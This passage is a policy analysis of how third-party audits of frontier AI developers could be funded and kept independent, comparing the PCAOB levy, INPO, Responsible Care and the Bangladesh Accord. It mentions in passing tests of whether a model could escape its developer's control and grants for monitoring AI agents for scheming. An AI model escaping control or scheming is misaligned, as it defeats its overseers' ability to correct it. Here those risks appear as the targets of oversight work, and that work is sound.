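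But Vals builds benchmarks that measure how well AI models perform industry-specific tasks. A bank or law firm might pay for such results, but it has much less reason to pay someone to find out whether a model could escape its developer's control. Vals's growth is therefore good evidence that the private market can supply commercial testing, but weaker evidence that it can supply the audits in these laws. Investors also expect a return, and a firm under pressure to grow may be especially reluctant to lose its biggest customers.

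Broader commercial work could still make an evaluator more independent. If the evaluator in the example earned half its revenue from hospitals and insurers, losing one of its five frontier developers would cost it $1 million a year, and it would break even. But the commercial work could take up the time of staff who understand frontier models, who are scarce.

### Rubber-stamping and capture

The best argument for creating a market by law is that it provides steady demand. Developers would need an audit every year, so evaluators could hire permanent staff and invest in better methods. Illinois would have to change its law to end the audits, while METR's donors can decide on their own to stop giving. How long the demand lasts would still depend on politics, as the federal bill's effect on the Illinois law shows, but legislatures usually act more slowly than disappointed donors or clients.

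Steady demand for audits doesn't make them honest. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and auditors whom the plants chose and paid still filed false reports on a large scale. SB 315 and the FRONTIER bill have developers choose and pay their evaluators in much the same way. Supporters could reply that Gujarat's regulator rarely checked the auditors' work, and that the FRONTIER bill at least allows for repeat assessments and requires reports to go straight to the government. That is a fair reply, but it implies that licensing works only if the government pays skilled people to check the evaluators, and that the protection weakens as the government spends less on those checks.

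Critics also worry about capture, in which the companies come to control the system meant to oversee them. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Industry support can help a good law survive, but these endorsements are less impressive because SB 813 doesn't require either company to do anything. The software industry was also divided, since the Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. SB 813 also tells the state to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts, in the groups that help write its standards. Officials need people who understand the technology, but the companies have the most staff to send to these groups and the most to gain from mild standards.

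The shortage of qualified evaluators makes both problems worse. A regulator with only two competent IVOs would hesitate to revoke a licence, because that would remove half the market. It might also license weaker firms to create competition, which would let developers choose a more lenient evaluator. Freedman told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital", which should help over time, but money can't quickly produce people with years of experience testing frontier models. Under the FRONTIER bill, the compliance period for every very large developer would begin once the government had licensed a single IVO able to take on work.

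AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments of developers' risk. An IVO under the FRONTIER bill would have much less at stake because it would be immune from most lawsuits. But insurers have little data on catastrophic AI failures, and after several years without one they might compete for clients by lowering their standards as well as their prices. The largest disasters could also cost more than any insurer could pay, leaving the government to cover the rest.

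## The PCAOB: oversight of company auditors paid for by a compulsory levy

Listed companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as AI developers will choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law. But company auditing has a second layer of oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors. A levy on listed companies and broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, pays for most of the board's work.

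The company still pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it, just as rating agencies have a reason to please the bond issuers that pay them. The levy pays for inspectors who might find out that an auditor has been too lenient.

### Enron and the end of self-regulation

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it more than the audit fee. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

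Until 2002 the profession had mostly regulated itself, with audit firms reviewing each other's quality controls. A firm had little reason to be hard on a competitor that might review it later. After a second huge fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. In a 2024 statement, *Integrity And Transparency In Financial Reporting*, Jaime Lizárraga, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that the Senate vote was unanimous and the House vote nearly so, and described the old arrangement as a "self-policing system" full of conflicts of interest.

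The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but left companies paying for their own audits. The PCAOB took over checking the auditors. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection. Inspectors examine how a firm trains and pays its people, then go through the files of the audits they think are most likely to have problems.

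### How the levy works

The board draws up its own budget, but the SEC must approve both the budget and the levy. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget and Annual Accounting Support* (2026) describes the process for the 2026 budget. The board sent the SEC an outline in March 2025, received guidance and submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC responded on 26 November, the board adopted a final budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

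The levy covers the board's costs that remain after subtracting the registration and annual fees paid by audit firms. By law, the levy can't exceed the board's costs. The 2026 levy was $306.0 million, of which listed companies owed $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

Each listed company's share depends on its average monthly market value over the previous year:

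company's bill = total charged to companies × (its market value ÷ market value of all paying companies)

A company with 0.1% of the total market value would therefore have owed $280,300 for 2026. Broker-dealers pay in proportion to their net capital. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, companies worth $75 million or less, investment companies worth $500 million or less and broker-dealers with net capital of $5 million or less generally pay nothing.

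Failing to pay the levy is illegal, and the board can report it to the SEC. The board also publishes lists of companies and broker-dealers that have no overdue bills. The rules as first proposed gave companies a right to petition for a correction, according to FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding*.

Two other provisions in U.S. Code's *§ 7219. Funding* would be worth copying. The board has to spend the fines it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so it can't raise its own budget by punishing more firms. The act also let the Treasury advance money for the board's first year from the SEC's unspent funds. Even an industry-funded scheme may need some public money before it sends out its first bills.

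### Did inspections improve audits?

The best evidence on investors' trust comes from Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. They reasoned that the more investors trust a company's accounts, the more strongly its share price should react to the same unexpected earnings news.

The board started inspecting different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For the large American audit firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors were outside the first inspections. Share prices' reaction to earnings news rose by almost 20% more among the clients of inspected auditors. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%.

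Other changes after Enron, including other parts of the act, might explain some of the effect. But the effect wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, and it was stronger in companies exempt from the act's main new rule on internal controls. The researchers also found an increase among clients of small auditors. The board had spread these auditors' first inspections over three years, so the researchers could compare American companies with each other at a time when few other parts of the act were taking effect.

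This is fairly convincing evidence that inspections increased investors' trust, but not that they increased accuracy. Gipper had also been a research fellow at the board, and Leuz had advised it.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Some foreign governments barred the board from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. The auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls and to warn that a client might go out of business. Their clients also seemed to manipulate their earnings less. The two groups had shown no such differences before inspections began.

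However, the warnings may be a poor measure of quality. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with inspectors' findings on individual audits. Audits that included such a warning tended to have more deficiencies. Aobdia suggests that auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer. The other two measures don't depend on this result.

It is less clear that the published reports help anyone choose an auditor. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that clients of small audit firms whose reports listed serious deficiencies were more likely to correct their accounts later. Reports on large firms did not distinguish good auditors from bad ones. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that auditors say their clients take little interest in the details. If so, inspections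 probably work mainly because auditors fear the board, so their effect depends on how strict the board is.

### A levy in a hostile political climate

The act says the levy "shall not be considered public monies", and the board doesn't need Congress to vote it a budget each year. This has protected the board's income from annual budget fights, but not from other political pressure.

An early challenge reached the Supreme Court in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). Under the act, the SEC could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It removed the board members' protection, which allowed the SEC to dismiss them at will, but left the rest of the act in force, including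 the levy. The SEC used this power in 2021 to remove the chair after a change of administration.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board. The Senate removed that provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent four decades at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" in Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

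The budget also fell, from the $399.7 million the SEC approved for 2025 (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*) to $362.1 million for 2026. The board planned to cut 47 jobs, leaving 817, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. It reduced the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. Kara Stein, then a board member, pointed out that the act allows pay comparable to the private sector's, which she called essential for regulating such a complex profession, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move following SEC*. An AI inspectorate would have an even greater need to offer comparable pay, given what AI developers pay their staff.

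The levy fell by 18.4%, about twice as much as the budget. Unspent money probably explains most of the difference. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* puts the 2026 budget 3.7% below estimated spending for 2025, which implies that the board spent about $24 million less that year than it had budgeted. Atkins welcomed the smaller budget and said the levy "functions as a tax" on companies.

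The levy only partly protects the board from government budget disputes. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the SEC's response to the board's preliminary budget, because Congress funds the SEC. The White House budget office also applied an automatic federal spending cut to the board, even though the board's money isn't legally public, and the board had to set aside $20.6 million of its 2026 budget. The board gets such money back the following year, so the cut is more of a delay than a loss.

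By late 2026 the board still had a substantial income. According to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, it had adopted a $350 million budget for 2027 and was awaiting the SEC's approval. That was 12% less than in 2025. Few AI evaluators could lose most of their leadership and still expect to keep 88% of their budget.

### Fewer faults found

Changes in the board's work are more worrying than the cuts. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of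 quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Checking systems may be more efficient, but a firm can have good procedures on paper and ignore them in a difficult audit.

The board's latest inspection results for the four largest firms have already raised suspicions. Inspectors call an audit seriously deficient when the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts turned out to be wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives these rates:

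| Inspection year | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. By the blog's calculation, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the latest one for all four firms only once in 14,000 times. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but inspectors choose them by risk, so a change in how they choose audits could also have lowered the rate.

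The firms may have improved. But when the rate fell the year before, the board published a study explaining why, and this time it did not. The blog's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request, but admits this is speculation. The law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't check. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by publishing how many draft findings it had withdrawn and why, even if it had to keep the details confidential.

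### Britain's mixture of levies

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also inspects auditors, collects money from more groups than the PCAOB does. The law requires the audit profession to contribute through its professional bodies. The FRC's *Funding* also lists levies on listed companies, large private companies, public bodies, insurers and pension schemes. The pension levy is £3.40 per 100 members for schemes with at least 5,000 members, so a scheme with a million members pays £34,000.

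The FRC gets some of its money from those its work protects, including pension schemes, which rely on accurate accounts to decide where to invest. A similar AI levy could charge banks or hospitals that use frontier models, which would make the inspectorate less dependent on a few developers. But the FRC collects from groups outside the audit profession by agreement with the government, and voluntary or loosely agreed contributions are easier to stop than the PCAOB's levy, which American companies owe by statute.

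### What an AI levy would cost

Suppose Congress wanted $200 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, shared in proportion to revenue. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. On a combined revenue of about $135 billion, the levy would take about 0.15%.

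The Axios figure needs particular caution because The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. A run rate also projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, so it exceeds what a growing company has earned in the past 12 months. The table shows the bills under different assumptions.

| Assumption | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays | Share of revenue |
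|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of $70 billion and $65 billion | $104 million | $96 million | 0.15% |
| OpenAI's revenue is $40 billion | $76 million | $124 million | 0.19% |
| Both have half the reported revenue | $104 million | $96 million | 0.30% |
| OpenAI stops paying and Anthropic covers the gap | Nothing | $200 million | 0.31% |

Both companies were growing quickly, so by December the true share may well have been below 0.15%. The levy would be small on any of these assumptions, but it would still raise more than the checks would cost at first. Six audits at the AAL-3 level would cost about $24 million a year by the earlier estimate, and repeating a fifth of that work to check the evaluators would add about $5 million. Together, these costs equal 0.02% of the two companies' reported revenue.

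The small number of companies is a bigger problem than the amount. The PCAOB's levy falls on thousands of firms, so no single firm can do much harm by refusing to pay. In the AI example, each company provides about half the money, and a lawsuit by either could leave the inspectorate short of funds for months. A reserve equal to a year's spending would help. Adding other developers would also help, but Google and Meta earn much of their revenue from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would charge them for business that has little to do with frontier AI. A levy on AI revenue alone would give them a reason to record that revenue under another heading. Spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER bill already uses as a threshold, might be a fairer basis.

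Congress would also have to choose between a fixed budget and a fixed rate. The PCAOB sets its budget first and then divides it among companies, so growth in the stock market doesn't raise its income. If AI revenue doubled, an inspectorate funded this way would still get $200 million unless the government approved more. A fixed rate of 0.15% would instead bring in about $400 million, which would help the inspectorate keep up with rising salaries. But the inspectorate would lose income in a downturn, when companies might be most tempted to cut their own safety work.

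### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, and a system for accrediting AI auditors. The Gujarat trial, which included repeat measurements, supports the general idea of checking auditors' work. But copying the PCAOB exactly would leave developers paying their own auditors, so for AAL-3 audits the levy would have to fund the evaluators as well as the inspectors.

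One objection is that an AI inspectorate would have little to inspect against. The PCAOB checks audits against detailed written standards, while AEF-1 mostly covers the conditions under which evaluators work. An inspectorate's findings could at least help write more detailed standards.

Delay may be a more serious difficulty. The board published the results of its 2025 inspections of the largest firms in August 2026. With a similar delay, an AI inspectorate would often be criticising the evaluation of a model that its developer had already replaced. It would have to re-run some tests within weeks, and for that it would need its own access to the models.

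Critics of the PCAOB also doubt that it is worth copying. Gipper and colleagues quote one who called the board "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak", like the system it replaced, though their own results suggest that it did better. Because so few people can evaluate frontier models, most inspectors of AI evaluators would have to come from those evaluators or from AI developers. The PCAOB also draws on former auditors, but it can recruit from a profession of many thousands. Hiring a dozen good inspectors might leave AI evaluators badly short of staff, so the inspectorate would have to start small, perhaps with staff on loan who never review their own employer's work.

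## Nuclear power, chemicals and AI: industry associations that pay for their own checks

American law makes listed companies pay for the body that inspects their auditors. The companies that run America's nuclear plants have paid for their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979, though no law made them set it up. The American chemical industry started a voluntary scheme called Responsible Care ten years later, with much weaker results. AI developers have pooled only a little money so far, and most of it has gone to research.

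### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded INPO later that year because they saw that an accident at one plant could harm them all. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every operator of a US commercial nuclear plant had been a member continuously since INPO's founding.

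Each member pays dues based on how many sites and reactors it has. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or about $3 million for each of its 27 members, and most of it came from dues. INPO had about 360 staff, some of them on loan from members for 18 to 24 months. Members also lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. If each stayed for three weeks, they did the work of about 35 full-time staff. Their employers presumably kept paying them, so this was in-kind support from members rather than volunteer labour.

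About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of 15 to 20 people, including some from other companies. They watch the plant at work, observe its operators in a simulator and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond what the law requires. The plant gets a list of strengths and weaknesses and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). INPO gives the rating privately to the company's chief executive. The company then commits to specific improvements, and the next team checks whether they worked.

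INPO relies first on peer pressure. Jim von Suskil of the power company NRG Energy said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" about their results and how they will improve. If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though it had never suspended a member as of 2007.

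Suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) checks INPO's reports for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. The rating agency AM Best says NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024), so a suspended member would have few alternatives. NEIL's policyholders also own it, which gives them a financial interest in each other's safety.

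The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further and close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO, judged it a surprising success. As King and Lenox summarise his work, he pointed to the small number of companies, the limited competition among them, and the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Dues paid for the inspections in place of public money, but INPO still needed a public regulator to back its authority.

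### Safer plants and secret reports

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

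INPO's checks have also failed to prevent serious problems. In 2002, severe corrosion was found in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose operator had been an INPO member all along. INPO partly blamed a poor safety culture at the plant and told every other plant to study the case.

Members may not pass INPO's evaluation reports to outsiders, although INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site. Secrecy probably makes engineers more willing to admit mistakes, since they needn't worry about newspapers or lawsuits. But people living near a plant rated 4 can't find out its rating, and researchers can't check whether INPO's teams are too lenient. An AI inspectorate on this model might make developers safer, but it would give the public less information than METR's joint report on four developers did.

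This much secrecy is easier to accept if a strong regulator can see the findings, and critics have long doubted the NRC's strength. In the 1990s, the Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* accused the NRC of giving in to the industry. More recently, a roundtable summary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), said that developments over the past year had challenged the NRC's independence. INPO was still active and helped write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If the NRC became much weaker, INPO would keep its dues and its link with the insurer, but it would have less to threaten a stubborn member with.

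### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program set out more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

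Many chemical companies never joined the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members' emissions improved no faster than non-members', and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so their evidence that the scheme did harm is weak. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress that probably had little to do with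 the scheme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account better for firms' choice of whether to join. They predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly change pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana.

An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants and found no average fall in pollution relative to plant size. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The change between versions suggests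 that the exact figure is uncertain, but neither version found that the scheme reduced pollution on average.

The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is again uncertain. It would make sense for membership to reduce accidents more than pollution, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and workforce, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

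Members may also have benefited from a better reputation without polluting less. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its scheme.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on their emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

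One possible reason is that the certifiers checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association had by then replaced its codes with a "modernized management system". A company can run such a system properly without cutting its emissions. The Illinois audits of developers' compliance with their own safety plans could have the same weakness.

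### The AI Safety Fund

The AI industry's closest equivalent is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) put its size at more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic backers the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn.

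The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Faculty, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. The average grant was about $450,000. The projects included automated testing for biological risks and ways to monitor AI agents for scheming. This work may give evaluators better tests, but the grants don't pay anyone to check the same developer every year. The announcement came about a year after the fund asked for proposals, which is a long time in AI testing.

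An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This made the fund less independent, because the developers' own association now manages money for organisations that test its members' models.

In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed the fund's size as "$10 million+", the same as at its launch, and said the remaining money would go to narrowly defined research projects. Probably less than half of the original sum was left after the second round. INPO's budget for 2007 alone was about eight times the size of the whole fund.

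### A proposal to pool money for assessments

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed something closer to INPO in Tech Policy Press. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Developers would therefore no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly, two of the changes that Gujarat's pollution trial made together.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for a leading company, and contributions would grow with the industry. Six companies would provide $60 million to $300 million a year. Even $60 million is more than double the rough cost of six AAL-3 audits. But a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so the formula would need to count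 rental costs too.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this would help with antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors pool money. They cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before.

They also propose several safeguards:

- assessors would need a record of testing models and good security of their own
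- the fund would approve methods of evaluation and update them as the technology changed
- a second person would check important work (the "four-eyes principle")
- assessors would change companies after a set period
- they could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions

These rules would protect assessors well while companies stayed in the fund. But the fund would find it hard to enforce sanctions against a company that can leave, and if it expelled the company, it would lose that company's contribution. The plan also doesn't explain why a company would join if its competitors were already paying.

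### The free-riding problem

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared scheme while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose six developers each decide whether to put a dollar into a fund. Each dollar pays for evaluation that makes customers and governments trust AI more, and that trust is worth 50 cents to every developer, including those that don't pay. Each dollar is therefore worth $3 to the group, but the developer that pays it gets back only 50 cents.

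If all six pay, each receives $3 in benefits and is $2 better off. If one refuses while the other five pay, it receives $2.50 and spends nothing. Refusing is better by 50 cents however many others pay, so all six may refuse and gain nothing. The table shows how different rules would change one developer's decision when the other five are willing to pay.

| Rule | Gain if it pays | Gain if it refuses |
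|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary fund | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Insurer gives contributors a 60-cent discount | $2.60 | $2.50 |
| Half of the benefit goes only to contributors | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| Refusal carries a 10% risk of regulation costing $6 | $2.00 | $1.90 |
| Nobody pays unless all six sign | $2.00 | Nothing |

An insurance discount has to exceed 50 cents for each dollar a developer contributes. For a contribution of $4 million, about the cost of an AAL-3 audit, the discount would have to be more than $2 million a year. An insurer could afford that if the evaluation reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim by more than 0.2 percentage points, but it couldn't know whether it did without a long record of claims. If the insurer refused to cover non-members at all, the penalty could be far greater than the dues, which is why suspension from INPO is such a serious threat.

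Membership benefits make paying worthwhile only once enough companies have joined. In the table's example, a developer does better by paying if at least three others pay, but better by refusing if only one other does. The Frontier Model Forum already shares information on threats and vulnerabilities, and it could restrict some of this to companies that contribute. But withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw could harm the public, so the Forum would have to choose carefully which benefits to restrict.

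The threat of regulation works best when it targets the company that refuses to cooperate, as when INPO shows the NRC its assessment of one plant. Threatening the whole industry is weaker, because each company can hope the others will do enough to prevent regulation. This is a smaller problem with six AI developers than with hundreds of chemical companies, since one refusal among six is much easier to notice.

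An agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs prevents free-riding, but it also lets any of the six end the fund by withdrawing. Contributors could reduce this risk by paying for several years in advance, and a compulsory levy would remove it.

Nobody knows whether the real benefit is close to 50 cents. If it were 15 cents for each developer, the six would gain only 90 cents in total from each dollar, and even a united industry would have no financial reason to pay, though the evaluation might still be worth the money to the public. A developer that expected to gain more than a dollar for each dollar it paid would pay even if the others refused, but the fund would then depend on one of the companies it assessed.

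The benefit will also differ between companies. A company that expects a bad report may lose from the evaluation and want to stay out. Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, but it let them join without an outside check.

### Which of INPO's supports AI developers have

There are even fewer AI developers than nuclear companies, which is an advantage, but their position is otherwise less favourable. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has listed ways in which nuclear power differs from other industries: one accident transformed the industry, and its companies mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

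AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI were wary even of independent evaluators, so neither is likely to let a Google engineer inspect its systems for three weeks. An AI version of INPO could therefore borrow few reviewers from its members and would have to hire more staff of its own.

Developers also suffer less from each other's accidents. A business that stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, so one company's accident may bring its competitors more customers. A large enough disaster would probably hurt them all, but a company deciding how much to contribute this year may care more about winning customers from a competitor.

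Insurance so far gives AI developers little reason to cooperate, because they have no equivalent of NEIL, whose cover nearly every nuclear company needs. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI is difficult to insure because its risks could be global, and argue that insurance won't be a useful incentive without clear liability laws. They compare their plan with the German inspection associations known as TÜV. These began after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Those entrepreneurs stood to lose property in the next explosion, whereas an AI developer may lose much less than its victims unless the law makes it pay for their losses.

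AI developers also face a much weaker regulator than nuclear operators do. The NRC can shut down a reactor, while the fines in the Illinois law are small for a developer with revenue in the tens of billions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, an American commission recommended that the oil industry police itself more strictly, with INPO as a model. The commission wanted this "as an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

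Anthropic, which favours pooled or government money in the long run, could make a voluntary fund more likely by promising a fixed sum for several years if the other large developers do the same. That would secure the initial funding, but a developer unhappy with its first assessment could still leave when the agreement ended, without losing its insurance or its right to operate.

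## The Bangladesh Accord and the Global Network Initiative: companies and civil society sharing oversight

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Within weeks, clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a contract with trade unions. Unlike the nuclear and chemical schemes, which the companies controlled themselves, the Accord gave unions half the votes and the right to take a brand to arbitration. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies and human-rights groups launched in 2008, also shares control with outsiders but gives them much less power to enforce its rules.

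### A contract that unions could enforce

According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 40 brands, two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions signed the first Accord, which ran for five years. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. Two campaign groups, the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium, signed as witnesses and attended meetings without a vote.

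The brands paid for the inspections through yearly fees of up to $500,000, based on how much each brand bought from Bangladesh. The Accord hired its own engineers, who checked factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and it published each factory's results and repair schedule. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, the factory owners therefore did not choose or pay their inspectors.

If an owner refused to fix a safety problem, such as a blocked fire exit, the brands buying from the factory first notified it that it was breaking the rules, then sent a formal warning. If that failed, none of the Accord's roughly 200 brands could buy from that factory or any other with the same owner.

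The contract also bound the brands. In 2016 the two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, took two brands to arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, claiming they had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, in December 2017 and January 2018, and their names remain confidential. The second to settle paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, about $13,000 each, and the rest went to a union fund for workers.

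The first Accord covered more than 1,600 factories. By the time it ended in May 2018, they had fixed about 85% of the dangers that engineers found on their first visits, by the Accord's own count. Its engineers went back to check that the repairs had been made. It is hard to tell how many of the repairs were due to the Accord, because the government and other buyers were also demanding them after Rana Plaza and there is no comparison group of factories.

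### The Alliance, which had no unions

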